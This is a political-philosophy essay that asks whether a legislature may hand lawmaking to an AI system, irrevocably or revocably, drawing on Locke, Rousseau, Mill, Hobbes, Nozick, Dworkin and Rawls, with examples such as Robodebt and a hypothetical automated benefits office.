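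They read Locke the same way, as forbidding a legislature to give lawmaking away for good but not to lend it. Wurman (2021), in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, rejects this and thinks that Locke's writing supports a nondelegation doctrine. Hamburger (2020), in *Delegating or Divesting?*, says that Mortenson and Bagley's central historical claims are mistaken. Locke's wording supports Wurman, because Locke says in section 141 that people can be bound only by laws enacted by the lawmakers they chose. An agency's rule is not such a law, even if the legislature could cancel it. But Locke's reason for the rule supports the other side, because an agency that the legislature can overrule tomorrow is more like the estate agent's assistant than a new owner.

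The Charter breaks Locke's rule on either reading. A milder Charter, in which an AI system makes laws that the legislature can repeal, would satisfy the rule on Mortenson and Bagley's reading but break it on Wurman's.

### Applying the law and making it

The agency in the Benefits Office example could say that none of this applies to it, because the legislature wrote the disability rules and the AI system only decides who meets them.

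Applying a law is hard to distinguish from making one. Mortenson and Bagley (2022), replying to their critics, argue that eighteenth-century theorists could not neatly classify rulemaking as legislative or executive by its scope, subject or effect. Marshall distinguished "important subjects", which the legislature must settle itself, from matters of less interest, where others may fill in the details. But a rule treated as a detail may still be important to a claimant who loses her income because of it.

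Two questions give a more workable line:

- Could someone who knows the law and the facts show that the decision was wrong?
- If she could, would anyone have to listen and correct it?

An AI system is applying the law if the law is clear enough to show when a decision is wrong and someone will correct the system's mistakes. If the law is too vague to show that any decision is wrong, the system has to supply a rule of its own. If nobody will correct its mistakes, people have to live by its decisions, even those that conflict with the law.

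Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this works when the law is clear. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system spread each person's annual income evenly over twenty-six fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. The system would assume she had earned 500 dollars every fortnight and send her a bill. As Lazar puts it, Robodebt applied rules it had no business applying. Lawyers could prove this because the law set a different rule. But claimants had to live under the system's rule until someone with the power to stop it listened.

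In Lazar's example of online copyright, governments have left much of the enforcement to platforms, which usually avoid liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. A platform risks more by removing too little than by removing too much, so its software predictably takes down lawful material as well. The statute still protects that material, but nobody corrects the mistakes, and Lazar concludes that the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

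Suppose the law entitles anyone who is "unable to do substantial work" to payment from the Benefits Office. When a claimant is in a coma, the system is plainly applying this law. For less obvious cases, it scores each claim from 0 to 100 and pays those that score at least 60. If 2,000 claimants score between 50 and 59, a pass mark of 50 would pay all of them, and the phrase "substantial work" doesn't determine which mark is right. Each caseworker used to judge only a few borderline claims, but the pass mark decides all of them, so whoever chose it has made a rule.

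The Benefits Office therefore falls partly on each side of the line. The agency could move it to the applying side by publishing the pass mark, having it approved by the legislature or a minister who answers to the legislature, and letting claimants appeal to someone who can overturn the result.

The Charter would let the system make law, even if it were drafted to look as though the system only applied it. Suppose it required the system to "apply the principle that laws must serve the public interest". The system could then write a whole tax code and claim to be applying one short law. American courts have accepted instructions almost as vague. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required the Federal Communications Commission to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". But nobody could show from such words that one tax rate is lawful and another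 is not, so the system would be making law.

Under this test the Commission also makes law, but it remains a delegate because Congress can overrule or abolish it. The distinction between applying and making law therefore identifies the handovers where it matters most whether anyone can take the power back, but it doesn't settle which handovers are permissible.

### Whether a will can change hands

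Since Locke leaves the people free to appoint an AI lawmaker, the more ambitious claim needs other arguments. Rousseau gave one in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762):

1. A people governs itself when the general will, its shared will for the common good, directs the state.
2. One person may want the same thing today, but nothing can guarantee that he will want the same thing tomorrow.
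3. A people can say that it wants what he wants now, but it would be absurd to say that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow.
4. So a people can let someone else exercise its power, but cannot let him will on its behalf.
5. A people that promises simply to obey has a master, and is no longer a people.

Intent alignment challenges the second premise. Rousseau thought that lasting agreement between a ruler and the general will could only be "the effect not of art, but of chance", but alignment researchers are trying to produce it by design. A system that tracked the public's changing wishes might succeed, but the Charter's system follows the legislature that set it up. Even a system that tried to follow the living public could get the public's wishes wrong, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a public has a single will to discover. People would not have given up their will if they could correct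 the system's mistakes about it. Otherwise, they would have to accept the system's account of what they wanted.

People bind themselves for the future whenever they take out a mortgage, so the third premise would be too strong if it meant that they can never do so. But a borrower promises to pay definite sums without promising to want whatever the bank wants.

Even if every premise is true, people might still have reasons to obey a master, such as safety. Rousseau shows only that they would not be governing themselves. His argument therefore works against someone who says that the people rule through the Charter, but not against someone who admits that they don't and thinks they will be better off.

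Rousseau accepts some delegation, since he says that rulers' commands can count as the general will if the people are free to oppose them and stay silent. This resembles Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, applied to a whole people. By this standard, a legislature could let an AI system make rules that voters could overturn. But the freedom to oppose may require more than a legal right. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that AI weakens the general will by moving public debate onto private platforms and by eroding people's personal and collective will. If so, people could keep the legal right to overturn a system while gradually losing the ability to organise against it.

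### Free not to be free

John Stuart Mill's argument, in *On Liberty* (1859), is about a man who sells himself into slavery:

1. The reason to leave people's choices about their own lives alone is that we value their freedom.
2. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future freedom in a single act.
3. So the reason for respecting his other choices is not a reason to respect this one.
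4. So the law should not enforce the contract.

The slavery argument doesn't apply neatly to the Charter. A slave loses control of his body and work, while a citizen loses her vote and may gain personal freedom if the system makes liberal laws. People also give up some things permanently, such as a donated kidney, without anyone objecting.

A better comparison is the all-seeing despot who governs well, whom Mill imagined in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He objected that the people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs if their thinking changed nothing. This prediction seems more likely to come true for an AI system that makes all the laws than for one that decides benefit claims. Mill did not condemn temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, so how long the power lasts was evidently an important part of his objection.

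Lazar reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines someone who bases every decision on what an astrologer says and, by luck, does very well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and he says the same of a community that relies on systems nobody can really understand. His argument counts against even the milder Charter. But the astrologer's client can stop whenever she likes, so she has not sold herself into slavery.

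### Signing up other people

Another argument doesn't depend on any theory of freedom. I can give up my own claims, but I can't give up yours. However many people agree to the Charter, their agreement cannot bind anyone who didn't agree, and one objector is enough to show that the people as a whole have not consented. (Those who are born later could not even be asked.)

Lazar makes a version of this argument against digital platforms. When people share their data, companies can use it to draw conclusions about others who have shared nothing. If a man gives a company his DNA, it also learns something about his sister. Lazar thinks such consent is morally doubtful because we have no authority to make other people bear the burdens of our consent.

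If consent failed whenever it harmed others, hardly any consent would be valid. A shopper who uses the self-checkout may slightly reduce the number of jobs for cashiers, but she has still validly agreed to scan her own shopping. A man who gives a company his DNA may also validly consent to its use of that DNA, but he can't give it permission to use what it has learned about his sister. Similarly, a claimant who accepts the AI system in the Benefits Office can give up her own claim to a caseworker, but not her neighbour's. If the agency then dismisses the caseworkers because most people accepted the system, it can't justify this to the neighbour by pointing to other people's consent.

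Majorities routinely impose burdens on dissenters, as they do with ordinary taxes. Defenders of majority rule can justify these burdens by appealing to everyone's equal say instead of to consent, so the argument need not condemn them. But they can't use this defense for a law that takes the equal say away.

### Hobbes's covenant and Nozick's slaves

Thomas Hobbes thought that people could give up governing themselves, and that they would be wise to do it. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued roughly as follows:

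1. Without a common power over them, people live in fear of one another, in a state of war.
2. Only a ruler with undivided power can reliably prevent this.
3. So each person makes a covenant, or binding agreement, with all the others to accept whatever the ruler does, on condition that they do the same.
4. The ruler is not a party to this covenant and cannot break it, so the subjects may not cancel it without his permission.

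Ernest Barker, in his introduction to *Social Contract*, contrasts Hobbes's "contract of surrender" with Locke's, in which people give up only their power to punish. He also notes that for Hobbes a people exists as one body only through its ruler, whereas Locke's society can exist without one. This helps explain why Hobbes's subjects can't take their power back, since without the ruler there is no people to do it. Rousseau thought almost the opposite, that a people stops existing once it has a master.

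Hobbes's argument depends on how bad the alternative is. Surrender may be better than war, but citizens who reject the Charter face only another election. A defender might say that powerful AI brings back the danger of war, because rival groups will fight over who controls it unless they hand control over for good. That would be a reason to make it very hard for one group to seize the system, but a government can do that and still let everyone change the arrangement by an agreed procedure. Hobbes himself thought the duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect his subjects.

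Nozick reached a similar conclusion from individual rights. Near the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, calls this an asymmetry, because Nozick also says nobody may enslave anyone else. Nozick later admitted he had never been convinced by it but could not see how to avoid it. Layman thinks Nozick could have avoided it, since his view that persons are inviolable is a reason to reject voluntary as well as forced slavery.

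The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) denies that Nozick's point was to allow people to sell themselves into slavery, but it is discussing a different passage, a story in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* about people who sell shares in themselves, including the right to decide which drugs they take and whom they fight. At first a few buyers dominate many others. Nozick says this is "not unjust" because it arose through voluntary steps from a starting point that was not unjust. After more trading, everyone owns one share in everyone, which looks much like a democratic state. The Fraser Institute is right that the story is an allegory about the growth of the state, but the same reasoning would justify an AI government if everyone under it had sold it the right to rule them.

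Nozick's view that people may sell themselves into slavery would not justify the Charter, which a legislature passed by a vote. In his story, a few young people refuse to join. Some of the directors argue that they tacitly consented by growing up there, but hardly anyone accepts this, because "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". In the passage on slavery, Nozick says that nobody may make certain choices for another person, even if people may make them for themselves. Mill disagrees with him about whether people may sell themselves, but neither thinks that anyone may sell someone else.

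### Whether it is enough to be able to take the power back

Most people accept some transfers of public power, and the obvious difference between these and the Charter is that governments can reverse them. For example, many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates because ministers are tempted to cut them before elections. If ministers could overrule the bank every month, few people would believe its promises about inflation, so the arrangement works partly because it is hard to reverse.

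The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but this decision is reversible. The government still sets the inflation target, and in extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank directions, which lapse unless Parliament approves them. Parliament could also end the Bank's independence by an ordinary law. The European Central Bank is harder to change, since every member state would have to agree to amend the EU treaties. But it has a narrow task, and the public can see the inflation rate.

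Membership of the European Union involves a much larger transfer. EU institutions make laws that bind people in the member states directly, and some members, such as Germany, joined without a referendum. On a strict reading of Locke, Germans would have no duty to obey these laws, which is hard to believe. In 1964 the EU's Court of Justice called the transfer a permanent limitation of the members' sovereign rights, but since 2009 Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union has expressly allowed members to leave. Leaving took Britain three and a half years, from the vote in June 2016 to January 2020, even though it still had a parliament, courts and a civil service that could take the work back. Voters in member states also have some influence over EU law without leaving, because they elect the European Parliament and their own governments.

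Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that German institutions cannot give the European Union the power to decide how much power it has. The ruling is close to Locke's view that a delegate cannot expand the power it was given.

But some irreversible transfers are permissible. In 1947 the British Parliament gave up its power to make laws for India, and it can't take that power back. Few people think it exceeded its authority, because the power went to representatives of the people who would live under the laws. Whether the previous holder can take a power back matters much less than whether the people who have to obey can take it back or change who holds it. Under the Charter, the people who have to obey can do neither.

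A right to take power back can also be worthless in practice. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it for four years. When the act was due to expire in 1937, his party was the only one left in parliament, and parliament renewed it. An intent-aligned AI system would not take over a legislature on its own initiative, but the people directing it might use it to do so. The Benefits Office could become unable to take power back, without anyone intending it, if the last people who know how to decide a claim retire. In section 220 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that telling people they may replace their government once they are in chains is "rather mockery than relief", and that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape from it.

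It therefore helps if a delegation ends unless someone renews it. Suppose the two houses of a legislature disagree about whether to keep an AI system. The system stays if the delegation lasts until both houses repeal it, but goes if the delegation lapses after four years unless both houses renew it. With an expiry date, the legislature also has to keep enough people who can take over the system's work.

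A delegation may be wrong even if people can really take it back. A lawmaker with a one-year term can have someone executed in the first month, so section 135's limits on what any lawmaker may do still matter. Being able to end a delegation also doesn't show that anyone had the right to begin it. If a cabinet put an AI system in charge of tax law without asking the legislature, the legislature's power to stop it would not make the first year's taxes binding.

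The milder Charter could avoid these problems if the people had authorised it, it left basic rights alone, and it lapsed every four years unless both houses renewed it. Rousseau's argument would not apply, because voters could still oppose the system's laws. Mill's would apply only weakly, because voters would not have given up their freedom for good. Citizens who had voted against the Charter would have about as much reason to obey the system's laws as they have to obey an agency's rules, and they could campaign to let the Charter lapse.

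## Hypothetical consent and the original position

Even the milder Charter would have opponents, and nobody could honestly tell them that they had consented to it. Their government could instead tell them that they would have consented if they had considered it fairly and known the facts. This hypothetical consent is convenient for anyone who wants to hand decisions to an AI system, because the government doesn't have to ask people and they get no chance to refuse.

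### The painting and the poker hand

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical agreement is not binding. Suppose that on Monday you own a painting, don't know what it is worth, and would accept 100 dollars for it if a neighbour offered. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it to him for 100 dollars on Wednesday. You were lucky that he didn't make the offer on Monday, but that gives him no claim on the painting.

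The argument runs:

1. An actual agreement is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they turn out to have made a bad bargain.
2. Someone who would have agreed if anyone had asked her has made no agreement.
3. Her reasons for agreeing might also be reasons why it is fair to apply the terms to her.
4. But then those reasons justify applying the terms, and the agreement she never made adds nothing.

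Dworkin illustrates the last step with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, the players find that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first player says the second would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the question before the game. If that is true, it may suggest that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with money at stake would object. But if the second player can show that it isn't fair, his hypothetical agreement leaves him nothing more to answer. He might also have agreed only because he badly wanted to play, in which case his agreement wouldn't even suggest that the rule is fair.

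The agency in the Benefits Office example might tell a claimant that at twenty-five, when she was healthy and paying taxes, she would have agreed to a cheap automated system. This is like telling the owner of the painting what he would have done on Monday. If the system is fair to her now, the agency can defend it by pointing to its accuracy and appeals process, without mentioning what she would once have agreed to.

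Dworkin accepts that hypothetical agreement sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would want a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one. The man loses nothing by not being asked, since he would have agreed at that moment and in those circumstances. An agency could use the same reasoning to renew the benefit of a claimant in a coma, but it can contact most claimants and ask them.

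### Evidence of good reasons

One reply to Dworkin is that imagined agreement is useful even though it isn't agreement. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) describes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories that use consent to show that a person has exercised her will and theories that use it to show that she has the right kind of reasons. Imagined agreement can't show that she has exercised her will, but it may show that she has those reasons. Similarly, a chess player might ask what a grandmaster would do in her position. The grandmaster's choice would be evidence that a move is good, but it wouldn't make the move good.

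Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, adds that Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to every use of hypothetical consent. Some philosophers use imagined agreement to work out what morality requires, for example that we should not harm one another. Hardly anyone thinks this duty depends on our having agreed to it, so it doesn't matter that the agreement is imaginary. Political principles are harder to defend this way, because many people think a state needs its citizens' consent. In *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Stark concedes that imagined agreement may not create political obligation, but argues that it can still make political arrangements legitimate.

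This reply therefore offers a justification for the agency but doesn't establish that the claimant has a duty. She may have good reasons to want a quick and accurate system, and those reasons may help to justify running one, but they don't show that she must repay 900 dollars when the system has made a mistake.

Her reasons are also probably not enough to justify the agency's power, since they would apply equally to an accurate system run by a rival agency or a private company. To justify a particular agency's power, an imagined agreement would have to cover who runs the system as well as how well it works.

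### Respecting what people care about

Enoch's own reply gives imagined agreement a larger role. He compares two unconscious patients who both need a transfusion. One would have accepted it, while the other is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing it. The transfusion would benefit their health equally, but giving it to the Christian Scientist is more troubling because it goes against something central to her life. Treating an unconscious patient who would refuse only out of fear of needles doesn't violate anything he stands for, since he may wish he weren't afraid.

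Dworkin could object that the patients' reasons for accepting or refusing, rather than their hypothetical consent, still provide all the justification. Enoch answers with an analogy. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. Likewise, a patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or hopes to finish a philosophy paper, but her doctor needs to know only that she would accept it. Enoch doubts that this reply works as well when the question is what someone would accept if she were rational, because that may just be asking what there is good reason to do. Governments that appeal to hypothetical consent usually appeal to what a rational citizen would accept.

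He also thinks that consent protects two things. One is a person's ability to live by her own deep commitments, which hypothetical consent can sometimes protect too. The other is her right to have the last word on certain matters, which he calls sovereignty. If Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she doesn't violate his deepest commitments. But how much salt he eats is his decision, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions.

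Political authority is largely about who gets to decide, so Enoch calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He gives the example of a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives nobody a say. He grants that the match would count in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. The Charter would have the same problem even if engineers aligned its system with the commitments of every living citizen instead of those of the legislature that set it up. Enoch's reply could show that such a system is less objectionable, but not that anyone has a duty to obey it.

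### Pitkin's reading of Locke

Hanna Pitkin (1966), in *Obligation and Consent—II*, argued that consent theory, as Locke and Joseph Tussman present it, becomes a different theory when examined closely. Locke says people agree to government, but he also limits what they could have agreed to. They cannot hand over a power they don't have, and he writes that "no rational creature can be supposed to change his condition" for the worse. We can therefore work out the terms without knowing what anyone actually said.

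Pitkin concludes that a person's obligation depends on the character of the government. If the government is just and does what governments should do, she must obey it, and if it is tyrannical, she has no such duty. What matters is whether she ought to consent to it, not whether she has. (David Estlund's later theory of normative consent takes up a similar idea.)

Unlike the other replies, this one yields a duty. But the duty comes from the quality of the government, so Dworkin could ask why anyone should still call it consent. This wouldn't trouble Pitkin, who sees no reason to treat keeping promises as more basic than obeying authority, or to derive one from the other. *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*, a 1989 critique, calls her use of hypothetical consent unclear and reformulates the idea so that consent is subjective, citizens may dissent, and the ruler must take account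 of what they want.

The quality of a government also doesn't settle which people owe it obedience. Pitkin notes that a bystander can judge another country's government without ever having been obliged to obey it. If the Benefits Office in the next country has a better AI system than the one in yours, its decisions still don't bind you, so something besides quality must connect you to your own country's office.

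### What Rawls used the original position for

Deciding whether a government deserves obedience requires a standard of justice, and John Rawls proposed a way to find one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this as an agreement among free and equal people, or their representatives, on the basic terms of cooperation. The parties know general facts about economics and psychology, but a "veil of ignorance" hides their own wealth, talents, religion and place in society.

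Rawls argued that people in the original position would choose two principles. One gives everybody the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to obtain.

Rawls did not think that this imaginary agreement binds real people. He says we should care about it because we already accept its conditions, or could come to accept them after reflection. For example, if you think it unfair for rich people to write a constitution that favours the rich, you can test a constitution by asking whether you would accept it without knowing how rich you were. Dworkin therefore treats the original position as a halfway point in a deeper argument, which he thinks rests on everyone's right to equal concern and respect. Used in this way, the original position justifies principles, and Dworkin's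 example of the painting doesn't refute that justification.

Rawls needs another step to get from the original position to a duty to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), he thinks most citizens, even of a reasonably just society, have no general obligation to obey its laws, because obligations in his sense come from voluntary acts. He relies instead on a natural duty to support just institutions. The agreement of the parties in the original position can help to show that an institution is just, but a citizen's reason to obey it is this natural duty.

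### Trading away the vote

Rawls counts the right to vote and hold office among the basic liberties, and he gives these liberties priority over economic gains, at least in societies able to secure them. On his view, a government may not take away people's votes in return for making everyone richer. More growth under an AI lawmaker would therefore be the wrong kind of benefit to justify the Charter.

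Rawls lets governments restrict a liberty to protect liberty as a whole, so a defender of the Charter could argue that an AI system that never censored or persecuted anyone might protect freedom better than elected politicians. But Rawls accepts a complete denial of equal liberty only as a step towards conditions in which everyone can enjoy it, and a permanent handover is not such a step. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he adds that people cannot validly waive their basic liberties, however freely they agree to do so, which means that on his view even a unanimous referendum could not authorise the Charter.

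Rawls also wanted the political liberties to have their "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have about the same chance of influencing politics, whatever their wealth. This matters for delegations that people can revoke, because a legal right to revoke isn't enough if whoever holds the power can use their wealth to keep it. Suppose the vendor of the Benefits Office system earns a billion dollars a year from it and spends fifty million on election campaigns, while claimants can afford to spend nothing. Each claimant still has a vote, and the legislature can end the contract whenever it likes, but claimants have much less chance than the vendor of influencing its decision.

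The "strains of commitment" are a further obstacle to the Charter. Rawls says the parties must not agree to anything they might be unable to live with, since their agreement is final. A citizen who does badly under an ordinary government can hope to replace it. Under the Charter, she would have to obey for the rest of her life, and so would her children. Someone who isn't sure she could bear this cannot promise it in good faith.

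The parties have to consider how things could go as well as how they probably will, so it isn't enough that the system might govern so well that nobody felt any strain, or that people might get used to it. Their own agreement is irrevocable, but it can still rule out an irrevocable handover, because the principles they choose keep later citizens' power to change their laws, and the Charter takes that power away.

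### Choosing for the worst case

Rawls's best-known argument concerns risk and uses the maximin rule, under which you choose the option whose worst result is best. John Harsanyi, an economist who used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, thought a rational person would instead choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely they are. In his version, you have an equal chance of being anyone in society, so you choose the society with the highest average welfare.

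The scores in this example are invented, and everyone gets the same score in each case. AI systems may turn out to govern well or badly. Human rule scores 4 either way. Revocable delegation scores 9 if AI governs well and 3 if it governs badly, because people suffer for a while before taking the power back. Irrevocable delegation scores 12 if AI governs well, because it can make long-term plans and nobody has to pay to keep human replacements on standby, but 0 if it governs badly, because nobody can stop it.

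| Arrangement | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected value at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Revocable delegation | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Irrevocable delegation | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Maximin selects human rule, because its worst result is 4, compared with 3 for revocable delegation and 0 for irrevocable delegation. Under Harsanyi's rule, the choice depends on *p*, the probability of the good outcome. Revocable delegation is worth 3 + 6*p* and irrevocable delegation is worth 12*p*. Human rule is therefore best when *p* is below 1/6, revocable delegation when *p* is between 1/6 and 1/2, and irrevocable delegation when *p* is above 1/2.

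Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a general rule. He imagined someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job who receives an offer of a much better one in Chicago, which he can take only if he flies there. Since the plane might crash, maximin tells him to stay at home. Rawls agreed that the rule is usually unsuitable. He thought it made sense when three conditions held together:

- The person choosing has reason to put little trust in any estimate of the probabilities.
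- She cares very little about gaining more than the minimum she can be sure of.
- The other options have results that she could hardly accept.

These conditions count more strongly against the Charter than in favor of human rule. There is no record of AI lawmakers from which to estimate how often they would fail over a century, and a result of 0 is presumably unacceptable. But a result of 3 is only slightly worse than the 4 that human rule guarantees, so someone who could live with 4 could probably live with 3. She may also care a good deal about the difference between 4 and 9 if it means a cure for her illness. Rawls's conditions therefore don't clearly support maximin for the choice between human rule and revocable delegation, and the parties could reasonably consider the odds.

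The example also assumes that human officials never do worse than 4. Suppose instead that the bad outcome brings a pandemic or war that human officials would handle disastrously, so that human rule also falls to 0. Under maximin, revocable delegation is then the best choice, because its worst result is still 3. It also ranks higher than human rule under Harsanyi's rule, whatever the odds. So whether caution favours leaving people in charge depends on how badly they might govern.

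All this assumes that people could take the power back in practice. If the last officials who knew how to do the work have retired, the value of revocable delegation in the bad outcome falls from 3 to 0. It is then no safer than the Charter, and its good outcome is worse.

Dworkin's objection applies again if anyone uses these figures to demand obedience. He distinguishes what is in a person's interest before the result is known from what turns out to be in her interest. Before a race, it might make sense to sell a ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid. It doesn't follow that someone may take your ticket for that price when the horse is about to win. Likewise, if the Charter was likely to succeed, accepting it may once have been in everyone's interest. But that gives citizens who never agreed to it no duty to put up with the result after it fails.

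It is easier to use the original position to reject an arrangement than to show that people must obey one. If people would refuse the Charter when none of them knew who would gain from it, this suggests that something is wrong with it. The critic doesn't have to claim that an imaginary refusal binds anyone, but someone who says people must obey because they would have agreed has to claim that imaginary agreement does.

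### From principles to a single claim

The parties in the original position choose only very general principles. Rawls describes three further stages, in which people gradually learn more. Delegates to a constitutional convention know their society's resources and political culture, but not their own place in it. Legislators then use general social and economic facts to make laws. Finally, judges and officials, who know all the facts of a case, apply the laws to particular people.

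The Charter belongs to the constitutional stage, and the principle of equal liberty gives delegates a reason to reject it. The Benefits Office belongs mostly to the later stages. Suppose legislators have to approve its pass mark, which determines whether 2,000 borderline claimants are paid. They could ask what mark they would choose if they didn't know whether they were one of those claimants or a taxpayer. This might make the rule fairer, but it probably wouldn't single out one number. Rawls accepts that several laws can be equally consistent with his principles, and that a fair legislative process then has to choose among them.

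Stone and Mittelstadt reach a similar view about theories of public reason, which require those in power to justify their actions with reasons everyone could reasonably accept. They think these theories have a role but are unlikely to answer many of the questions that automated decisions raise.

### AI as part of the basic structure

Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that distribute rights, duties and opportunities. He didn't intend them to govern directly how a church or a company runs itself. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that some AI systems now fall within their scope:

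1. Principles of justice apply to the basic structure.
2. The basic structure consists of systems in which people, institutions and technology work together.
3. AI increasingly shapes how some of these systems operate.
4. So principles of justice apply to AI when it is used in them.

Gabriel concludes that such systems need a public justification, must support citizens' rights and should produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements could change credit scoring, for example. Chung and Schiff note that an algorithm can apply the same procedure to everyone and still give lower scores to groups that have long been disadvantaged. On Rawls's view, a consistent procedure makes the results fair only if the background conditions are just.

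The Benefits Office is clearly part of the basic structure, but the Warehouse's scheduling software probably isn't, at least on its own. If most employers in the country used one vendor's system to decide whom to hire and dismiss, though, the system would affect people's opportunities as much as many laws do, and Gabriel's argument would apply. Workers would then have a strong claim that the system should be fair, but this would not show that they had agreed to it or that its instructions bound them.

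### Asking people behind a veil

In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total to test how people choose rules for AI when they don't know their own position. In one version, members of a group gathered wood in an online game, and some had fields with many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would concentrate on the fields with the most trees, which would increase the group's total, or help the players who were worst off.

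Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew. Participants' attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference. Those who didn't know also mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons, and they were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

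This last result does little to weaken the example of the painting. Participants kept to terms they had chosen in ignorance, but they had actually chosen them, so the result is little evidence about people who never chose. Participants also decided only how the assistant should share out its help. Nobody asked them whether it should have authority over them, or whether they should be able to withdraw that authority later.

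Other experiments suggest that the veil doesn't always lead people to put the worst-off first. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of students to choose a rule for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to make the poorest as well off as possible. Applied to the original scores above with a minimum of 3, the most popular rule would exclude irrevocable delegation whatever the odds. It would favor revocable delegation unless the chance of a good outcome was less than one in six.

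In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that people became more willing to favour the greater good after imagining themselves behind a veil of ignorance, including in a dilemma about self-driving cars. The options in these studies differed so much that the results don't really conflict, but the results make it risky for a government to announce what everyone would choose behind the veil.

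Some later work relies less on imagined choices. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model could draft statements of a group's common ground, and that participants tended to prefer these to statements by human mediators. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that developers should align AI systems with principles that come out of fair processes, not simply with what users intend. Real people could take part in such a process and object to its results. Taking part might give them some reason to accept principles they had argued against, but people who took no part would need a different reason.

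## Consent attributed to future generations

Nobody can ask unborn people to take part in a decision, however fair the process. If a legislature passes the Charter today, a woman born in forty years will live under its AI lawmaker without having had a chance to refuse it. A defender of the Charter might still claim that she has consented, because her ancestors agreed for her, because she would have agreed, or because she stays in the country as an adult.

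### Fathers and silkworms

Some of Hume's contemporaries said that government rests on an original contract from the distant past. Hume replied in paragraph 8 of his essay that this requires "the consent of the fathers to bind the children", which republican writers would never allow. Locke, for example, denied that parents could consent on a child's behalf. If a person's own consent is required, her ancestors cannot give it for her.

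In paragraph 28 Hume argues that each new generation should conform to the institutions already in place, for the sake of stability. If people lived like silkworms and butterflies, with one generation leaving all at once and another taking its place, the new generation could choose its own government and ignore its ancestors' laws. But human generations overlap, so newcomers arrive while the old institutions are still running.

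Suppose that adult life lasts sixty years, that the same number of people come of age each year, and that every adult votes for the Charter. Ten years later, a sixth of adults will have had no vote on it. After thirty years it will be half, and after sixty years all of them. This turnover is gradual, so there is no obvious day on which to ask for consent again.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead about nineteen years later, and concluded that every law should expire after nineteen years. The milder Charter lapses more often, every four years, unless both houses renew it. Newcomers would then have a say in whether it continued, though those who voted against renewing it would still not have consented.

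Hume's point about stability can't show that anyone has consented to the Charter, because he offers stability as a reason to conform that doesn't depend on consent. It is also weak support for the Charter once it is in force. Hume says that every institution needs some changes, and that violent ones are dangerous even when a legislature makes them. Passing the Charter would be a violent change, and the Charter would then prevent gradual ones.

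### Rawls's rule for saving

A government that claims later generations would have agreed needs a way to work out what they would agree to. Rawls offered one in section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* with his just savings principle, which specifies what each generation must preserve for the next.

In *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, Picchio (2024) describes Rawls's just savings principle as a schedule that sets how much of its output a society should save at each level of wealth. A poor society saves little because saving is hard for it, and a richer one saves more. The purpose is to make just institutions possible, which Rawls thought did not require a high standard of living. Once those institutions are secure, the required net saving falls to zero, and people only have to maintain the institutions and the wealth that supports them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's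 *Intergenerational Justice*, Rawls also expected each generation at that stage to leave at least the equivalent of what it had received.

A generation therefore has to pass on working courts and fair laws as well as factories. Picchio also counts education as capital, so a generation can save or use up the knowledge of how to judge a case or decide a benefit claim.

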